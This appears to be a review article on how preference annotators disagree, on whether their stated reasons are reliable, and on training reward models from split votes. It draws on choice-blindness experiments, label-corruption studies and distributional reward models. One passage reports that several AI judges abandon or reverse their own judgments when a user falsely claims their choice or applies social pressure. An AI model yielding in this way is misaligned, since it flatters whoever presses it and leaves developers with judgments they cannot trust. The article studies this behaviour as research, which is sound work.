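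When annotators disagree about a response with a checkable fault, such as a wrong date or a false medical claim, the best first guess is error, since some annotators will miss the fault. An expert can settle whether the response is wrong better than extra votes can. But annotators may also notice the fault and forgive it because the rest of the answer is useful, and only their reasons would show which happened.

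Some people disagree because an unclear request or ambiguous text has led them to answer different questions. VariErr provides the strongest evidence of this, since its annotators stood by conflicting labels a month later. It would be a mistake to treat these labels as noise or as a conflict of values. The annotators might agree completely if the request were clearer.

Length, format and tone are the most common sources of disagreement in everyday preference data, and taste is the most likely explanation. Movva and colleagues found that some annotators consistently prefer paragraphs to lists, which supports this. *Diverging Preferences* didn't test whether annotators would repeat their choices, so the share of these disagreements that would persist if the same annotators were asked again is unknown.

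Disagreements about harm, politics and refusals are the hardest to classify. People have real and lasting differences on these questions, but their answers can also depend on a few words in the prompt. A single vote is therefore weak evidence of what someone values, even though these are the questions where developers most need to know. Repeating or rewording a sample of the questions would be more informative than collecting more one-time votes.

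The back-pain pair combines several of these types. Annotator 3's preference for a kind tone is a matter of taste. Annotator 5's concern about cost reflects their priorities, while their belief that most sore backs heal is a factual claim. If all five annotators judged the pair again a week later with the order reversed, the developer would learn which votes were stable, but not which rested on a mistaken belief.

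## Whether written reasons show what drove the judgment

In the back-pain example, annotator 3 chose the cautious answer and gave its kinder tone as the reason. A developer who believes this will train the model to sound kinder. But the annotator may have preferred the cautious answer because it was longer or came first, and only then looked for something good to say about it. In that case the recorded reason is plausible but wrong, and a kinder tone would not make the annotator prefer the model's future answers.

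### Explanations made up after the fact

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) raised the classic doubts about whether people's stated reasons show what drove their judgments. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

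Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. In one study, readers of a passage from a novel said that a description of a messy crib had increased its emotional impact, though a version without the description moved readers just as much. People who had not read the description predicted the same effect that its readers reported, so the readers' own accounts were no better than an outsider's guess. On this theory, explanations are accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. A rater's explanation is therefore more likely to be accurate when the judgment was driven by a wrong date in the response than when it was driven by the response's position on the screen.

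The researchers concede that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that the stocking study concerns what caused people's decision process, not the process itself. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing that their order biased the comparison. This objection defends introspection, but it is little help to a developer who needs to know what caused a judgment.

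Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, 15 times each. On three of those occasions, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photo and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and no more than 26% by the most generous count. Their explanations for the swapped photos were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for photos they had really chosen. Some people praised features that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had really chosen, including one who said the woman had smiled when the woman in the swapped photo was solemn. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

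### Two hundred swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the swap with preference annotation. Fifty crowd workers each read 20 pairs of responses side by side from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and picked the better response in each pair. After half of the pairs, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. For four of these ten pairs, the page showed the response the worker had rejected.

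Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Wu then checked which response each justification described.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original choice contained |
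| Fits the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | Praises "a clear list of steps" that only the swapped response contained |
| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case from the third group, the participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed a response that called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

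Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly defend a choice the person never made, so the 91% is not the share of invented reasons. Where the swap was counted as undetected, 111 justifications were specific enough to trace to a choice, and 62% of those described the original one. Those participants may have written from memory without rereading the page, or noticed the swap and said nothing. Nobody asked them whether the page was correct, so they had to volunteer any objection in a box meant for something else. Nine people never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that whether someone noticed makes no difference to a dataset, because a person who notices and keeps quiet leaves the same record as one who doesn't notice. The distinction is still relevant to whether people invent their reasons.

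The design also made swaps hard to catch. The justification page removed the side-by-side view, which professional annotation platforms often keep. The texts were unfamiliar, and the two responses in many pairs may have seemed about equally good, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty people is a small sample, and AI models did most of the sorting of justifications, though Wu reports a manual check of the first round. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the responses, so the dataset records the choice the annotator actually made. The experiment therefore does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, or anything close to it.

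It does show that a convincing justification is weak evidence of what drove the choice. Justifications for undetected swaps matched ordinary ones in length and writing time, so a developer could not use these measures to screen them out. Even a justification that fits the original choice proves only that the person remembered the text. A developer would learn nothing from the generic justifications, over a third of the total, even if they were true.

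### AI judges under the same test

Developers might hope to avoid this problem by using language models as judges. Wu gave 200 pairs of responses to fifteen models from eight providers. For each pair, the model chose a response and explained why. Wu then thanked it for preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because they could reread their first answer in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it.

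A version of the message that applied social pressure was far more effective. It correctly named the model's choice, then called the other response much better and suggested reconsidering. Among the thirteen models with clean data, the median reversal rate was 91.4%. Some reversals may have been reasonable, since a second opinion is some evidence when two responses are close. But a judge that gives in this often adds little to the opinion of whoever is pressing it. The fifteen models tested include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have surpassed, so current judges may behave differently.

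### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment measured how much unreliable labels could harm a reward model. Wu reversed the labels on a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on unaltered pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the annotator's choice higher than the other response. The reward margin is how much higher the annotator's choice scores on average.

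Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little, with the smaller model losing 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and 4.5 points when 30% were. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. Suppose annotators choose response A over B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 16% of the labels are then reversed, A wins 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or 77%, of the recorded votes, and the gap shrinks to 1.2. A still scores higher, so accuracy stays the same. If every gap shrank in proportion, the harm would be slight, because the developer could compensate by making training favour high rewards more strongly. In practice, some rankings also changed. When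 30% of labels were reversed, the smaller model ordered about 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then judged the picks with the clean reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were reversed and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more responses. The highest score in a longer list tends to be higher whatever the scores measure, so rising scores don't show that the chosen responses are getting better.

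Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu reversed 30% of labels in two further ways, once for the pairs with the largest margins and once for the closest calls. Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear cases left it largely intact. The smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the clean one when the close calls were reversed, compared with 23% when the clear cases were.

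Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. Bradley-Terry training weights each pair by one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A correctly labelled pair with a score gap of 3 gets a weight of only 0.05, while a pair the model can't yet separate gets 0.5. Close calls therefore steer training once the model has learned the obvious distinctions. This explanation is incomplete, because a mislabelled clear case gets the largest weight, 0.95. Other pairs probably correct that mistake, since gross faults such as rudeness or nonsense recur throughout a dataset. But a subtle distinction may appear only in close calls, and if all of those are mislabelled, nothing else in the data corrects them.

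Real annotators are unlikely to do this much damage. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, but a person with no clear preference is closer to guessing and would be wrong about half the time. Close calls become dangerous when many annotators share a bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer response.

### A cause or a standard

Annotator 2 chose the cautious back-pain answer "because the warning signs are useful information". This could mean that the warning signs caused the vote, and that the annotator might have voted differently without them. It could also express a standard that a good answer to such a question should include warning signs. The annotator can be wrong about the cause and still sincerely hold the standard.

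People can sometimes report accurately what drove their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed on nine attributes such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reported weights and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that participants were not merely inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

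About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when those participants were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). A bigger difference from annotation is that the researchers had already divided each option into attributes, whereas an annotator comparing two long answers has to find the attributes first. The study also asked about qualities that people meant to weigh, while Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that nobody would defend. Both results can be true, since an annotator may know how much they care about tone without knowing that the order of the responses swayed them.

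A developer can directly test whether a stated reason drove a judgment by deleting the warning signs from the cautious answer and checking whether annotators who praised them change their votes.

A stated standard can be worth keeping even if it fails this test. If position on the screen decided annotator 2's vote, a developer wouldn't want the model to learn that, and the stated standard would be a better guide than the vote. But people can misapply a good standard. The participant who praised the Lucifer response for accuracy was right to value accuracy, but the response was inaccurate. Developers should therefore check separately whether the standard is good and whether the response meets it.

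An annotator's endorsement of a standard can also be fragile. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed people's answers on a survey of moral opinions. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier. If an annotator would defend either side when asked, developers should not train on the standard they give. The standard has better support if the annotator still endorses it later and it predicts how they rank responses they have not yet seen.

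### Asking in a better way

One safeguard, which Wu recommends but did not test, is to have annotators state their criteria before they choose. An annotator who writes down what a good answer about back pain needs before reading either response can't tailor the criteria to the response they prefer.

However, deliberation can change the judgment, and not always for the better. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and both giving reasons and rating every attribute of every course moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options look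 more alike. A long checklist could have this second effect on annotators.

Agreement with experts is a debatable test of whether a student likes a jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that views formed after giving reasons might be better informed, but argue that the change in view can do harm. A cautious design would record a quick vote, then the reasons, then an optional revised vote, and keep all three so that the developer could see whether deliberation had changed the result and in which direction.

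The timing of the explanation also matters. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment but, for some choices, kept the photo face down while an interviewer helped the person relive the moment of choosing. When the photo was turned over, people detected 80% of swaps. For choices without the interview, the detection rate was roughly as low as in the original experiment. Guided interviews would be far too slow for thousands of preference pairs. A quicker step in the same direction is to keep both responses on screen and ask for the reason immediately. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, note that people easily misjudge why others chose as they did, which is a reason to have annotators explain only labels they chose themselves.

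Asking people how confident they are in an answer, and whether they want to change it, helps reveal some of the altered answers they would otherwise miss. In an online survey on Argentine politics, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, showed people four of their answers again, two of them reversed. They asked how confident people were in each answer and then whether they wanted to change it. People asked to change about 45% of the reversed answers, compared with about 7% of the untouched ones. When they kept a reversed answer, their average confidence in it was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for similar untouched answers. That difference is too small to identify a single bad record, but it could help identify a bad batch.

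How well later confirmation works depends on how it is done. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of altered political answers in one experiment and 41% in another with a different procedure. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of altered answers, which were recollections rather than opinions. Neither study tested preferences between two chatbot answers, and such preferences may be harder to remember than one's political views. The closest evidence from annotation comes from VariErr, whose annotators later reviewed their own explanations and rejected some of them.

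Showing annotators some pairs again with the responses in reverse order is a check for non-attitudes, but it can also test their reasons. If an annotator picks the same response both times and gives the same reason, that is better evidence that the reason drove the choice than if the two reasons are unrelated. It still isn't proof, because people can repeat a plausible but false explanation of their choice as consistently as a true one.

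### When a model supplies the reasons

A developer can save time by showing annotators a model-written critique, or a draft rationale to approve. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far such text sways people. They took 200 question-and-answer pairs from two tests of common sense and had GPT-4o argue for or against each answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The model could defend "bedroom" as a quiet private space, or attack it on the ground that many people share one. People then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The averages for one of the tests, Social IQA, were:

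| Argument shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of argument made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This also happened on the second test, where the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46. Arguments for an answer raised ratings of wrong answers but lowered ratings of correct ones, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it seem doubtful. Showing people arguments for both sides did not restore their original judgment.

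The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change could reflect different raters. But that can't explain why correct answers were rated more than a point higher with an argument for them than with an argument against them. The participants were English speakers in the United States judging everyday situations, and people may respond differently to technical questions. Using AI judges doesn't avoid the problem, because arguments against correct answers lowered the ratings OpenAI's models gave by about 1.7 points, more than they lowered people's ratings.

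A model's critique that points out a dangerous dose in a medical answer should change an annotator's mind, and the annotator can check the claim. Persuasion is riskier when the annotator can't check the claim. If all five annotators of the back-pain pair first read that the direct answer "ignores serious causes", several may vote against it and repeat the phrase as their own reason. Agreement would rise, but the votes would no longer be independent, and the dataset would present the model's opinion as the annotators' own.

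Developers who want to use critiques can limit this by recording each annotator's vote and reason before showing the critique, and by marking which words a model wrote. They can also withhold the critique from a random share of annotators to measure how many votes it changes.

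## Whether models train and test better when disagreement is kept

Even if a developer has kept all five votes on the back-pain pair and has some reason to trust them, the votes help training only if a model learns something from them that it would not learn from the majority label. The model might get better at picking the response that most people prefer, or at recognising when people are split. One can improve without the other, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

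### Turning votes into a training target

The pair's soft label is 0.6 for the cautious answer, A. To train on it, a developer uses cross-entropy, a penalty that counts both options in proportion to their votes:

penalty = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the model's predicted probability that an annotator picks A.

| Prediction for A | Penalty with the soft label | Penalty with the majority label |
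|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 1.85 | 0.01 |

With the soft label, the penalty is lowest when the model predicts 60% and rises steeply as it becomes overconfident, whereas with the majority label the penalty keeps falling as the model's confidence increases.

The developer can also treat each label as its own training example. The best prediction is still 60%, and the only difference is that a pair with five votes counts five times as much as a pair with one.

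Neither method uses the annotators' identities, but one that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran described in 2022 does. A shared network reads the text, and a separate small output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. Each recorded label adjusts the shared network and the output of the person who gave it, so the back-pain pair pushes output 3 towards the cautious answer and output 4 towards the direct one. The trained model predicts how every annotator would label a new item. A developer can use the majority prediction, or use the spread of the predictions as a measure of disagreement.

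A model with a separate output for each annotator needs many labels from each person. A lighter model learns a short list of numbers for each annotator and feeds it, along with the text, into one shared output, so annotators with similar labeling habits end up with similar numbers.

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning system builds on predictions of this kind. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six people over 60 and six under 30. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would vote on a new item and returns the jury's verdict. It repeats the draw so the result doesn't depend on one selection.

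### Predicting a spread of scores

A standard reward model can express a split vote only by moving two scores closer together. A distributional reward model instead predicts the range of scores that different people would give. In the version that *Diverging Preferences* proposes, the model outputs a mean and a variance for each response. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve:

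- average difference = μ_A − μ_B
- variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The μ terms are the means and the σ² terms are the variances. The correlation ρ is high when annotators tend to score the two responses alike, and the researchers estimate it from the share of annotators who called a tie. They cut the curve into five regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the areas of the regions match the shares of annotators who gave each answer.

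For example, one hypothetical pair might have an average difference of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and another might have an average difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Answer | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 19% |
| Tie | 77% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 7% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |

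If annotators had to choose, they would split 60 to 40 on both pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model would give both the same score gap. But the responses in the first pair are nearly interchangeable, while about half the annotators have strong, opposing preferences on the second.

The second pair's average and standard deviation are both five times the first's, which is why forced choices on either pair look the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that a whole dataset of two-way votes has this ambiguity, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predicted votes. The ambiguity is limited, since a common multiplier doesn't change which responses have the widest spread. The fixed boundaries for ties and slight preferences in *Diverging Preferences* also determine the scale.

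For data without such grades, Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels to each response, one for whether it clears a low quality threshold and one for whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2.

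The method improved both reward models and later training on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the threshold labels in these experiments came from other reward models and AI judges, so they don't directly measure how people differ. Some of the gain may come from adding a second model's labels.

A bell curve has only one peak, so if half the population loves a response and half hates it, the curve wrongly puts many people in the middle. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this with a technique from image generation. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, and repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have any shape. Checked against repeated human ratings, its distributions had more separate peaks as human disagreement grew. Using it as the reward also improved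 the policy in later training. One version trained on 273,000 preference pairs that had no scores, so the researchers gave every winner and loser target scores a fixed distance apart. The spread in this version's scores probably comes from similar responses winning in some pairs and losing in others, since its training data didn't show how close each vote was.

### Do reward models notice a disputed pair?

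*Diverging Preferences* first tested ordinary reward models. The researchers trained them from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, once on majority or average labels and once on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would give two responses very different scores when annotators agree and similar scores when they don't.

One model was trained to predict helpfulness scores from HelpSteer2's combined labels. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on which was better and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties.

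Training on every label did not solve the problem, even though mathematically it should produce the right share for each pair. The average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave the response it preferred fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on ties. The model became less confident on both kinds of pair, probably because it has only the text of a new pair to predict from. If the text gives few clues about whether people will disagree, moderate predictions for every pair are safest.

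The researchers measured how well each model identified the strongly disputed pairs using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher "disputed" score than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For ordinary models, a smaller gap between the two rewards gave a higher "disputed" score. For the mean-variance model, the score also rose with the predicted spread. Accuracy is the share of individual annotators' choices that the model predicted correctly.

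| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. The study's headline improvement of 0.16 came from the mean-variance model on MultiPref, but from a different model on HelpSteer2. That model is a classifier that predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and it treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. The mean-variance model gained only about 0.09 on HelpSteer2.

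Modelling disagreement hardly changed how accurately these models predicted what people would choose. The model was also weak at detecting disagreement. Its score of 0.615 means that it puts a disputed pair and an undisputed one in the wrong order almost four times in ten.

Some of the improvement may come from more detailed ratings rather than from keeping every vote. The successful models learned from ties and degrees of preference, or from scores of 1 to 5, while the Bradley-Terry models learned only which response won. An older mean-variance method that ignored ties and strength of preference reached 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. It also treated correlation differently, so the comparison doesn't show that ignoring ties and strength caused the low results.

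### Less toxic models from the same ratings

Reward models are a means to a better policy, and Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested the finished models directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. The resulting 27,375 ratings covered 1,761 different prompt–response pairs, with about three raters per pair. Raters differed on the five-point scale in about 85% of cases.

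The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement differently in each. They used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table gives the average change in score compared with the same models before DPO.

| Training set | Labels per rated response | Change in toxicity |
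|---|---|---|
| Every rating | About 3 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 1, for roughly 15% of responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, a 53% larger reduction than the 0.158 from majority voting. This does not mean that the models' output was 53% less toxic.

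More data could explain some of the difference. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting left at most 1,761 labels and the unanimity rule left only about 260. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so for this comparison. Any method would struggle with so few examples, so the poor result for unanimous ratings is weak evidence against consensus.

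The averaged set had one label per response, like the majority set, yet it achieved about 85% of the extra reduction, and Ali and colleagues found it comparable to keeping every rating. Most of the benefit therefore required only that every rating influence the label, without more labels or a record of who disagreed.

Majority voting also suits this dataset poorly. If three people rate a response 1, 4 and 5, no rating has a majority. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, according to the extended version of their study, whereas averaging these ratings gives about 3. With three raters and five options, ties like this must have been common, which would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater. The experiment is good evidence against majority votes from small panels on fine scales, but much weaker evidence that preserving disagreement helps in itself. To test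 that, a researcher could give every method the same number of training examples.

The strength of people's judgments also mattered. When the researchers reduced the scale to agree or disagree, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242, although they also lost data by dropping neutral ratings.

The outcome measure limits what the study can show about pluralism. One AI model judged toxicity by a single standard, and the trained models can meet that standard without serving dissenting raters any better. Two human experts checked 50 responses, with 85% agreement. *Hidden Consensus* warns that training on diverse feedback can still reduce several acceptable answers to one selected target. The trained models also started out "uncensored", with little or no safety training, which left more room than usual for improvement.

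Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, a smaller difference than the 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking the majority.

### Simulated votes

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to restore. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model simulate them. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and turned the result into a margin:

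margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The training loss subtracts this margin from the score gap before calculating the Bradley-Terry penalty. In a 10–0 pair, the chosen response must therefore lead by one point more than in a 5–5 pair to get the same penalty. This teaches the reward model to score the two responses further apart when annotators agree than when they are split.

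The method is cruder than a soft label. When the simulated vote splits 5–5, the method reduces to ordinary training, which still rewards an ever larger gap in favour of the recorded winner. The margin also depends on how lopsided the vote is but not on which side won, so if all ten votes contradict the human label, the margin is still 1 and training pushes the human's choice even further ahead.

To test the method, three annotators looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, it stayed at 0.80. On 50 pairs from two datasets that the model had not trained on, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49. These samples are small, and the predictions were compared with three people's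 guesses about public opinion, not a public vote. Padmakumar and colleagues also acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can stand in for a varied population. Ten draws from one model may reflect its uncertainty more than the differences between ten people.

### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Developers often test chat models with an AI judge, which compares two models' answers and picks a winner or declares a tie. *Diverging Preferences* measured how often a judge using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark picked a winner.

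| Pairs on which annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significantly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was as decisive on the most disputed pairs as on those people agreed on. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a judge that picks it has correctly identified the majority's choice, but the benchmark gives that answer a full win, as though everyone preferred it.

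This scoring penalises models that follow a consistent policy on divisive requests, such as asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous or refusing when some people would consider an answer harmful. When annotators disagreed about whether a complying response or a refusal was better, the judge chose the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against those that didn't, while flat statements that the model could not comply won only 22% of the time.

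For ambiguous requests, the judge gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked what the user meant an average of 6.94. Both are reasonable ways to handle ambiguity, but a developer who trusts these scores would train the model to stop asking for clarification.

The researchers then used their five-way classifier to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and read the 50 it ranked as most divisive. In 21, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight were ambiguous. In six of those, a model had asked for clarification, and it lost in five. These are very small numbers from older judges, but they show how a benchmark score can partly reflect a policy choice. For example, if a tenth of a benchmark's prompts are ambiguous,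 a model that asks for clarification might win only one in six of those and half of the rest. Its overall score would be 47%, and it would look worse than an equally capable model that guesses.

*Diverging Preferences* recommends removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. That would stop them from penalising cautious models, but it would also leave those models' handling of divisive requests untested. A developer with several human votes per item could instead give each response credit equal to its share of the vote. A refusal that 40% of people prefer would then earn 0.4 instead of zero.

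### Predicting the split and predicting the person

A more direct test is to have a model predict the disagreement itself. In the LeWiDi-2025 competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues organised, systems predicted the soft label for each item in one task and each annotator's own label in the other.

The competition scored predicted soft labels by their distance from the human ones, so a perfect score was zero. For categories it used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Predicting 80/20 for an item that split 60/40 gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For rating scales it used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the misplaced share must move. Four annotators rated the question pair about alien craft −3, −1, 4 and 5. If a system predicted that everyone would answer 1, which is close to their average, it would be off by 4, 2, 3 and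 4 points. The distance is the average of these, 13/4 or 3.25.

For individual annotators, the score was the share of wrong labels or, on rating scales, the average error divided by the length of the scale. The table compares the best scores with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data.

| Dataset | Annotators | Best soft-label score | Baseline | Best individual score | Baseline |
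|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr (language inference) | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Systems did best on the two datasets in which the same four people judged all 500 items. On the paraphrase scale, from −5 to 5, the best system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. The leading systems also used the written explanations in those datasets, so their results can't be attributed to the long record of each person's labels alone. On irony, the best system still got 29% of individual labels wrong, and it was the only one to beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

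The top three systems overall predicted each annotator's labels first, then combined the predictions into a soft label. This supports keeping annotator identifiers even if a developer only wants to know how the whole group will split. The winner, Opt-ICL, was a large language model that received as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in its prompt. Its creators found that these examples produced large gains, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Demographic details, particularly nationality and ethnicity, did help some smaller models.

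Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in its training data, so the results show that a system can learn the habits of annotators it has already seen, but not whether it can predict the judgments of new people. Most users of a chat model took no part in annotating its data. The four datasets also contain no preferences between chatbot responses.

### Can a model guess the disagreement without votes?

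If language models could tell from the text alone how people would split, a developer would need fewer human votes. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) observes that few studies have tried to predict disagreement this way. One of the more thorough attempts is by Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*

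They compared three kinds of model reasoning. Models trained on human feedback answered both directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning first. Other models had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The researchers tested each kind at five model sizes, with and without worked examples. They obtained predictions either by asking for a percentage or by sampling ten answers and counting them, for a total of 60 set-ups. The tasks were hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness preferences in HelpSteer2.

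On items where people disagreed strongly, asking for a percentage gave a closer estimate than sampling did in 98% of matched comparisons. This casts doubt on the simulated votes in *Beyond the Binary*, which came from sampling.

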